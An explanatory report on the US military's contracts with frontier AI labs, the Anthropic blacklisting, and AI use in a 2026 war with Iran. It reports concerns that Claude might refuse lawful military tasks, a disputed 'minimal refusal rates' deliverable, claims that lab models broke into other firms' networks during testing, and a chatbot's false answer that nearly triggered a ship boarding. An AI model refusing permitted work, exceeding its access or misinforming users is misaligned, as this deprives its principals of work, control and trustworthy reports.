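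A misunderstanding between companies helped cause the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it, according to 24/7 Wall St. Michael heard about the question and told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and officials began to worry that Claude might refuse to support a future mission. The court record doesn't show what concerned the executive or that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. A phone call might have settled the question if the executive had asked the Pentagon directly.

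The worry about refusals was partly justified. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a mission, but a model's training can make it refuse a request, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon can retrain it. Tests before deployment should catch the obvious cases. But in a war, officers would give the model tasks that testers hadn't anticipated, and the lab might not be able to fix any resulting refusals completely until its next version.

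Removing a model also takes work once the military has built its routines around it. In February 2026 ASIS International, drawing on reporting by Defense One, estimated that removing Claude would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to change the data they fed into the models and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Sankar counters that the Pentagon did replace Claude, with no effect on operations, and that developers building on Palantir's software can choose which model to use. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the design he describes does make the Pentagon less dependent on any single lab.

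Having a choice of four labs' models inside Maven does not make the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir, because that choice would not help if Maven failed or an enemy broke into it. The military has other platforms, such as Ask Sage, which lets users query commercial models with their own restricted data. German reports that 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies subscribe to it. But Ask Sage is popular for summarizing documents and completing compliance paperwork, and moving a combatant command's targeting work from Maven to a system like that during a war would probably take far longer than replacing Claude.

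## What do the Pentagon's contracts oblige the labs to do?

Anthropic first supplied the military through Palantir, but by mid-July 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had direct contracts with the Pentagon. Those contracts and the 2026 agreements for classified networks require the labs to build trial systems, exchange information with the military and supply their models. No published clause obliges a lab to set chips aside for the Pentagon or to deliver more in a war, but the government has blacked out or withheld much of the text, so such a clause could exist.

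### How much money is in the contracts?

The CDAO signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with the other three labs in July. Each contract was worth "up to $200 million" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but at signing the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each lab, one percent of that ceiling, or about $8 million for all four. As far as the public notices show, it had no obligation to spend more.

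The War Department notice *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) doesn't name xAI, but it lists a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC beside Anthropic and Google, with an identical award. xAI almost certainly contracts through this company, because the Pentagon chose only four labs and the other three appear under their own names.

By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended its agreement with OpenAI by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by only one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. By then OpenAI had also agreed to supply its models on classified networks. The money for that work may come through another contract, such as one with a cloud company, or OpenAI may be charging very little for now. The known payments are tiny compared with the billions of dollars that labs spend on compute.

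It is unclear how long the agreements last. The War Department expected the work to finish in July 2026, but Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* gives July 2027 as the end date for AIQ Phase. All four are prototype agreements. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon requires this kind of contract to work out future partnerships, and that the project could lead to a production agreement.

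The contracts initially left the labs fairly open instructions about what to build. Officially, the prototypes were for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means running the department as an organization. The CDAO was especially interested in agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Such a system might detect that a truck needs a part, find the nearest one in stock and draft the order. According to The Intercept, the contracts also covered military intelligence and automated decision-making. OpenAI gave milder examples when it announced its award, including health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense.

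Anthropic planned to fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of specialized examples, such as old repair orders for a model that will help with logistics. This takes some of the lab's computing power and researchers' time, so the lab contributes more than access to an existing model. But fine-tuning takes far less of both than training a new frontier model. Anthropic did not announce how many prototypes it would build or how many people would work on them.

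The four labs would also compete for task orders, or requests for particular pieces of work, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A lab that won no orders might never receive much more than its first $2 million. Labs could presumably decline to compete for jobs they didn't want.

### What do the labs and the Pentagon tell each other?

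The best evidence of what the labs agreed to is more than 400 pages of 2025 contracts and later amendments, which The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Many passages are blacked out. All four contracts include an "information sharing" provision, under which both sides supply data and expertise.

The Pentagon may give the labs datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models and feedback on its AI strategy. They also brief officials on how well their models perform and what future ones may be able to do. Google has extra duties, such as teaching seminars on responsible AI and briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of the briefings are classified, so the labs need employees with clearances to take part.

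This exchange could save time in a war. Suppose the Navy has 2,000 questions about submarine maintenance, with correct answers written by its own engineers. A lab that has those questions can test its next model on them and fix the worst mistakes before delivery. Without them, the Navy might discover the mistakes only after delivery and have to wait for another version. Advance notice of a new model could also help, because officials could start preparing secure servers before the model was finished.

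Engineers and policy experts from the labs also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to a simulated crisis. An exercise about a war over Taiwan could be an easy way to discover that it is unclear who may approve extra servers. The scenarios are not public, so it is unknown whether any exercise has dealt with a shortage of compute or a sudden need for lab researchers.

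Finally, the labs forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who criticized the company's 2024 rule change, objects that this is a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence to support them and have emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during testing should help design safeguards. She would prefer independent assessment.

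Khlaaf's objection is a good reason for the Pentagon not to rely on the forecasts alone. But an outside assessor usually sees a model later than the lab that trains it, so the Pentagon would lose early warning if it stopped asking the labs. The conflict of interest seems worse in the labs' feedback on strategy, because they are advising the military on how quickly to adopt the AI they sell it.

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher who questioned the labs' red lines, reads the terms as creating a still closer relationship, with lab engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts do include a stated hope for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in areas that include intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, which supports her view that the labs agreed to much more than a software sale. But the public text gives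 little detail about what the prototypes do, so it remains largely unclear whether the engineers are building targeting systems.

After July 2025, later versions of the contracts added items that the labs must deliver. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were reports, new software, specially trained models or access to more computing power.

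One disputed deliverable was a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI both say that phrase comes from a draft, not the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none that it received was labeled a draft. Biddle also found a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number, P00003. The signatures prove that both sides agreed to some version of the amendment, but not that this version contained the disputed phrase. This matters because a duty to keep refusals low could force OpenAI to retrain or adjust a model for the military, which would take staff and compute as well as permission.

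### How did the contracts reach classified networks?

The 2025 agreements did not automatically cover classified work. OpenAI told Axios in February 2026 that it would need "a new or modified agreement" for that. The Pentagon wanted such agreements quickly because it was preparing to break with Anthropic, whose model was then the only one on its classified systems.

| Date | Companies | What they agreed to supply | What is public |
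|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Prototypes, up to $200 million per lab | Award notices and partly blacked-out contracts |
| By February 23, 2026 | xAI | Grok, its model, on classified systems | Press reports |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI | Its models on classified networks | Clauses that OpenAI published and a partly blacked-out amendment |
| Late April 2026 | Google | Gemini, its model, on classified networks | Press reports |
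| May 1, 2026 | Eight companies, including the three above | AI on IL6 and IL7 networks | A Pentagon press release |

xAI signed first, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The same article quotes a source who said on February 23 that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They had one four days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "definitely rushed".

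That speed is useful evidence about a wartime conversion. The two sides settled in days what the hypothetical lab with no defense business needed two months to settle, though they had talked before and already had a contract they could amend. Because of the haste, they had to strengthen the surveillance limits within days, and they had not yet formally signed the new wording on March 3, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

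The February amendment requires OpenAI to place some of its engineers with the military. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms. OpenAI also agreed to join a working group of labs, cloud companies and Pentagon officials on new AI capabilities and privacy. The group could become a place to plan for a crisis, but its published purpose does not include computing capacity.

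The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of how the military uses its models, the military's supervision of OpenAI's system, or both. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI. But the government had not yet released those companies' classified agreements, so the absence does not show that OpenAI negotiated stronger oversight than they did.

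Google brought Gemini to classified networks by amending its 2025 contract, as OpenAI had, according to Tom's Hardware. The amended contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot veto how the government uses the model, according to a source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the wording on surveillance and weapons as aspirational and without legal force.

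Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own. Suppose that in a war both companies' models refused to help plan a lawful attack on a port. If Google's safety settings caused its model's refusal, Google would have to help change them at the government's request, while OpenAI could decide whether to change its own. Google's duty is one of the few reported terms that could require a lab's engineers to do new work at the military's request.

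Google's contract did not require it to join every military project. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Two months later, it expanded the military's access to Gemini. A lab can therefore let the Pentagon use its model for almost anything and still refuse to have its own staff build a weapon.

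On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were included mainly for their models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large clouds, Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and also makes open-weight models, and Reflection was a startup that had not yet released a model to the public.

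A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight firms already had contracts and others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. The announcement was therefore partly a statement of intent. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed it as "long overdue" because users could compare several models and learn where each one fails, according to DefenseScoop.

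Congress had not seen the terms either. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She also asked whether the terms were identical and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful purpose" terms similar to those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the agreements probably differ in other ways, since Google and OpenAI reportedly accepted different rules on safety settings.

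Products sometimes became available long after a contract was signed. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was more than 14 months after OpenAI's first contract and 13 after xAI's. The classified agreements led to use sooner. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work once done with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

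The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a comparable agreement with a frontier lab since May. In September 2026 GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, added discounted ChatGPT access, billed by usage, to its government-wide offers. That makes it easier for an agency to increase its use, but the deal is separate from the Pentagon's own contracts.

### Could the Pentagon demand more in a war?

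No published contract with a frontier lab commits it to provide extra capacity in wartime, as the Pentagon's agreements with airlines do. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines pledge particular aircraft that the military can call up in an emergency, and in return they can compete for its peacetime business. A similar clause for an AI lab might require it to keep enough secure servers for 20,000 extra users and to make them available within a week at an agreed price.

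Google came closest to promising the Pentagon compute when it announced its 2025 contract. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Google vice president Jim Kelly (2025) writes that the Pentagon "may deploy" Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and use its entire AI infrastructure in the contiguous United States. He calls this unique among the Pentagon's cloud suppliers. But permission to use the infrastructure does not reserve any chips for the Pentagon. If other customers were already using all of them, the Pentagon would need priority over those customers, and Google did not announce that it would have any.

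Google's ordinary data centers would also be of limited use for Secret work, which needs separate infrastructure. For that work, the company offers Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without an internet connection and which the Pentagon has approved for IL6. Its capacity depends on how many machines Google and the military have installed for it.

The promise in the May 2026 announcement is even vaguer. The eight companies "will provide resources" to put their AI on classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. "Resources" could mean servers, engineers or money. A system for 500 users might satisfy that wording as well as one for 50,000, and nothing in the announcement requires a company to add capacity if demand rises.

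Nobody has published a price for a wartime surge either. The 2025 prototype agreements set fixed amounts for agreed work, but they don't set a price for ten times as many requests. Consumption pricing, as in the GSA deal, would determine the bill without monthly renegotiation, but it would not by itself oblige OpenAI to serve the extra requests. If serving them meant turning away commercial customers, a lab would probably ask for compensation, and the two sides would have to negotiate the amount during the war.

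The contracts offer real help only with rapid expansion. At signing, each had about $198 million left under its ceiling. The CDAO could also turn a successful prototype into a production contract without a new competition, and the OpenAI amendment shows that a willing lab can agree to major changes within days. This makes it easier for the Pentagon to buy more, but the lab would still have to agree to the new work and have the machines and people to do it.

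These contracts would therefore help the Pentagon most if a lab already wanted to cooperate. The lawyers could then finish their work long before engineers had installed more secure servers. If the lab refused, the published terms would give the Pentagon little power to demand more capacity, and officials would have to turn to legal powers outside the contracts.

Text the government has withheld could still change this answer. A commitment to supply compute might be among the blacked-out deliverables added to the 2025 contracts, or in the unreleased classified agreements with Google and xAI. The government would have good reason to hide such a commitment, because an enemy could use its size to estimate how much AI the American military expected to need.

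OpenAI's contract probably didn't include a large hidden reserve of computing capacity as of March 2026, because the Pentagon had committed only $2 million to the company. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, that would keep about 114 chips available for a year. Keeping 10,000 available would cost about $175 million, nearly the whole ceiling of one contract. A reserve is still possible, because OpenAI could have promised capacity without payment up front, or the Pentagon could be paying through another contract. But it would be strange for a company to promise to hold thousands of expensive chips idle for almost nothing. If a large reserve exists, it is more likely to be in an agreement with Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, which own data centers and already sell computing capacity to the military.

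## What did the 2026 war with Iran show about military use of frontier models?

On February 28, 2026, a day after OpenAI agreed to supply its models on classified networks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Claude, a frontier model, was already connected to the American military's targeting software, so the war became the first large test of the labs' military ties. The war was still going on in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). There is a lot of evidence about how the military used the models, but much less about how the war affected the labs' computing power and staff.

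### How much did Claude contribute to the strikes?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software. That was ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

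It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which could only assume that it had been central. Planners had also started work on the first 1,000 targets before the war. The United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, the Israeli military said in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and American planning for a war with Iran went back decades. Maven could rank the known sites and match them with weapons very quickly, but the opening pace also depended on slow work people had already done.

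The evidence that Claude was part of Maven is good. The Washington Post, which spoke to more than a dozen people about the strikes, described the American version of Maven as partly powered by Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, indirectly confirmed this in September by telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", as Vincent reported.

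Descriptions of what Claude did are less consistent. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude for "target identification". The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scanned and summarized documents.

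These could all describe the same work. Suppose Claude reads 40 intelligence reports and notes that three of them mention missile parts at one warehouse. If an officer then proposes the warehouse as a target, one colleague might say that Claude identified the target and another that Claude summarized documents.

Few of the people who described Claude's role could see all of it. The anonymous officials probably knew only their own part of the operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, would have known more, but he publicly mentioned only "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. Anthropic can't see what military users type. When it sued the Pentagon in March, its lawyers had to cite press reports as evidence that the military had used Claude in the attack.

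Estimates of how much language models speed up targeting are also poorly supported. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, the software that finds objects in images. CSIS repeats this figure from Manson's book on Project Maven but doesn't explain how the gain was measured.

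Maven was already very productive before Claude was added. According to CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Claude reached Secret networks only in November 2024. Much of the speed in Iran may therefore have come from Palantir's software and computer vision, and the military might have struck nearly as many targets without a frontier model.

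AI also helped with tasks other than choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. He may have been describing a system that doesn't use a frontier lab's model.

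### Why did the United States bomb a school in Minab?

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once belonged to the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as a military site.

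The first explanations pointed to human error. In March, officials told The New York Times that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have found the school.

Later reports described missed chances to correct the data. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (recounted in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

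In September Bloomberg reported that Maven was another cause. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry said some staff at Central Command had relied on it too heavily. Staff had entered the school into Maven along with other possible targets, and the software recommended striking it on the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that once took hours was taking minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the strike.

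A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir's denial may well describe its contract correctly, but the new features suggest that Maven could have run such checks before the war if someone had asked for them.

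The accounts mostly fit together. People entered the error in the database years before the war, and the speed of the campaign left little time to notice it. The accounts differ over the warnings. CNN's sources described alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, while Bloomberg's said users had expected too much of Maven. The two groups may have been talking about different systems.

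None of these reports establishes that Claude had any part in selecting the school. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, according to The Intercept. That is believable, given how little Anthropic can see of the military's use of its tools. The Pentagon could settle the question from its own records, but it hadn't released its findings by late November. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

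A chatbot's role is clearer in another incident from the war, which *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it gave the wrong answer that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which made the answer look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the evidence and stopped the operation. CNN's report, as Schuler relays it, doesn't name the chatbot, so the mistake can't be traced to a particular lab.

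In both incidents the military lacked careful checking, which is its own analysts' job, and more chips or researchers from a lab would not have directly supplied it. But the mistakes could increase demand for AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Checking 10,000 sites a day this way would take far more computing power than answering an analyst's occasional question.

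### Two million users on GenAI.mil

Most military users of frontier models use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and never use Maven. GenAI.mil is open to about 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It ran only on Google's Gemini until ChatGPT and Grok were added six months into the war. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing.

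GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin calls these daily users, but other reports don't, and the June figure is more likely to be everyone who had ever tried the platform. The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

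The September figures are more informative. More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and the Pentagon counted about half a million of the platform's users as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The war may have encouraged some of this growth, but user numbers would probably have risen quickly in peacetime too, because the platform was new and Pentagon leaders were promoting AI anyway.

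Some of those users could do little with it. In September an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The official also couldn't build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could finish work in 20 minutes that took four hours on government systems.

This is one anonymous official's experience and may not apply to the whole platform. In July the GenAI.mil task force trained Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents, so at least some users seem to have had tools that this official lacked.

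The limits affect how much computing power the military needs. A person typing questions might send 30 requests a day, while a program connected through an API could send 30,000. If most of the 2 million users have only a chat window, they add a fairly small load for companies whose consumer chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Giving those same people agents could multiply the load, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much compute the Pentagon would want in a larger war.

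### Did the labs divert anything to the war?

The accounts by CSIS, The Intercept and the Washington Post cover how the military used the models, not whether any lab postponed a training run or a product, reduced service to its customers, or moved chips or staff to military work because of the war. The lack of such reports is therefore weak evidence that labs made no such changes. A proper check would compare each lab's release dates, outages and staffing before and after February 28.

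Even a thorough check that found nothing would rule out only a large diversion of chips to military work. If a lab with 100,000 chips diverted 50,000, its customers would notice slower service or its next model would be late, but probably nobody outside the company would know if it diverted 1,000. Labs rarely publish their training schedules, and a delay can have many causes besides a war.

Anthropic's model was the one in Maven when the war began, and the company's share prospectus gives some indirect evidence about whether it kept developing new models during the war. The prospectus covers the first half of 2026, four months of which were wartime. Anthropic spent far more in that period on research and future models than on serving customers, so it clearly didn't stop preparing new models. The prospectus can't show whether that spending would have been higher without the war.

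Anthropic's commercial business also seems to have done well in the war's early weeks. A federal appeals court noted evidence that the company had gained financially from refusing the Pentagon's terms, and quoted Amodei telling employees that its app was second in the App Store, according to a copy of the order on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*). But Anthropic was an unusual case because the Pentagon was removing its model during the war. A lab on better terms with the government might have received more requests for help.

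A surge of military requests to Claude in March would have strained the secure servers rather than Anthropic's commercial service. No official has said publicly whether those servers ran short of capacity. A shortage would be an early sign of the problem a larger war could create.

OpenAI's contract contains the clearest sign of lab staff moving closer to the war. The February amendment places OpenAI engineers with the military and allows them to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, so an OpenAI engineer could in principle have worked at Central Command's headquarters during the campaign. The published clause doesn't say how many engineers would go, and it isn't evidence that any went to support operations against Iran.

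The war also created some defensive work at the labs. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user of Claude who was collecting information on American naval forces and building material for targeting them. A lab needs investigators to find such users whether or not it has a military contract. This work probably occupied a small team and had little effect on research.

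Palantir, rather than a lab, could supply much of the engineering the campaign needed. It built the new checks into Maven after the Minab strike, and it employs former senior officers, some of whom have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

### Why is this weak evidence about a war with China?

In the war with Iran, the US military used models the labs had already trained, over existing connections. That is plain use, the mildest of the four levels of conversion. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon asked a lab to put military requests ahead of other customers', hand over capacity or redirect its research, so we can't tell from the war how a lab would have responded to such requests.

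The fighting was also much easier for the United States than a war with China would be. By July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor, citing Axios. Against China, planners would have to follow many more ships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers, and a list of their positions could be out of date within hours. Models would have to process new reports continuously, and the secure servers would need much more inference capacity.

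China could also attack the supply of computing power. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a war over the island would probably stop deliveries. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon could expect to buy more capacity later, but in a war over Taiwan it might have to take capacity from existing users, which would make priority and reallocation much more important.

Nine months of war with Iran required so little from the labs that one could instead conclude a war with China might not require much either. This is plausible for staff work and planning. CSIS's figures imply that Maven had about 80,000 users in the spring of 2026. Even if each used a model as heavily as 100 ordinary customers, the load would equal that of 8 million customers, which a large lab could handle if it had enough approved servers.

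The argument is much weaker for agents that run around the clock, and even weaker for training. A long war against a country with its own frontier labs could give the Pentagon a reason to want new models built for military tasks. The war with Iran provides almost no evidence about how quickly a lab could supply them.

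## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and how long did it take to replace its models?

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. American forces attacked Iran the next day with Claude still running inside Maven, and the Pentagon spent much of the war replacing Claude. The replacement is the best evidence so far of how quickly the military can switch frontier model suppliers.

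### How did the talks break down?

The dispute began with talks in fall 2025 about whether to expand the Pentagon's use of Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that went mostly in Anthropic's favor. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic kept only its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

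From December 2025 to early March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language. Amodei justified the limits by describing how the models behaved and where they failed, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it couldn't accept the limits. In public the two sides were further apart. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

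Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

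Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said he could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

Trump announced his ban in a social media post the next afternoon and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and a boycott that barred any company doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to order that boycott. Although his department called Claude a danger to national security, Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

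OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the same day. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his employees that The Information later published.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier Michael had signed the memo describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with the company, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's archive of court cases.

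### Was Anthropic a security risk?

After the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, the Pentagon still had two serious arguments.

Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in military operations. But even that role could be a problem in a war, because an officer with ten minutes to stop an attack could hardly wait for a company's decision.

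The other argument was about future versions of Claude. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it made little difference whether the current model was safe, because everyone knew the Pentagon would need another in three months, and that one would be "totally different" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic would train that model and could build in new limits. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

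Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic answered that it had stated its restrictions openly and had never tried to interfere with an operation. The Pentagon would also have a chance to find unwanted changes when it tested each new version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, only the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic still set the company apart.

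Katsas's argument is a good reason to worry about depending on any AI lab. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train new models that the Pentagon can't fully inspect, and any of these companies could build in a limit or make a mistake. The argument is a weaker reason for excluding Anthropic, since a restriction announced in advance is easier to plan around than a hidden one.

### Why can both court rulings stand?

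Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law behind the second designation lets an excluded company go directly to that court within 60 days of the notice.

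| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of acts, and also "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
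| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

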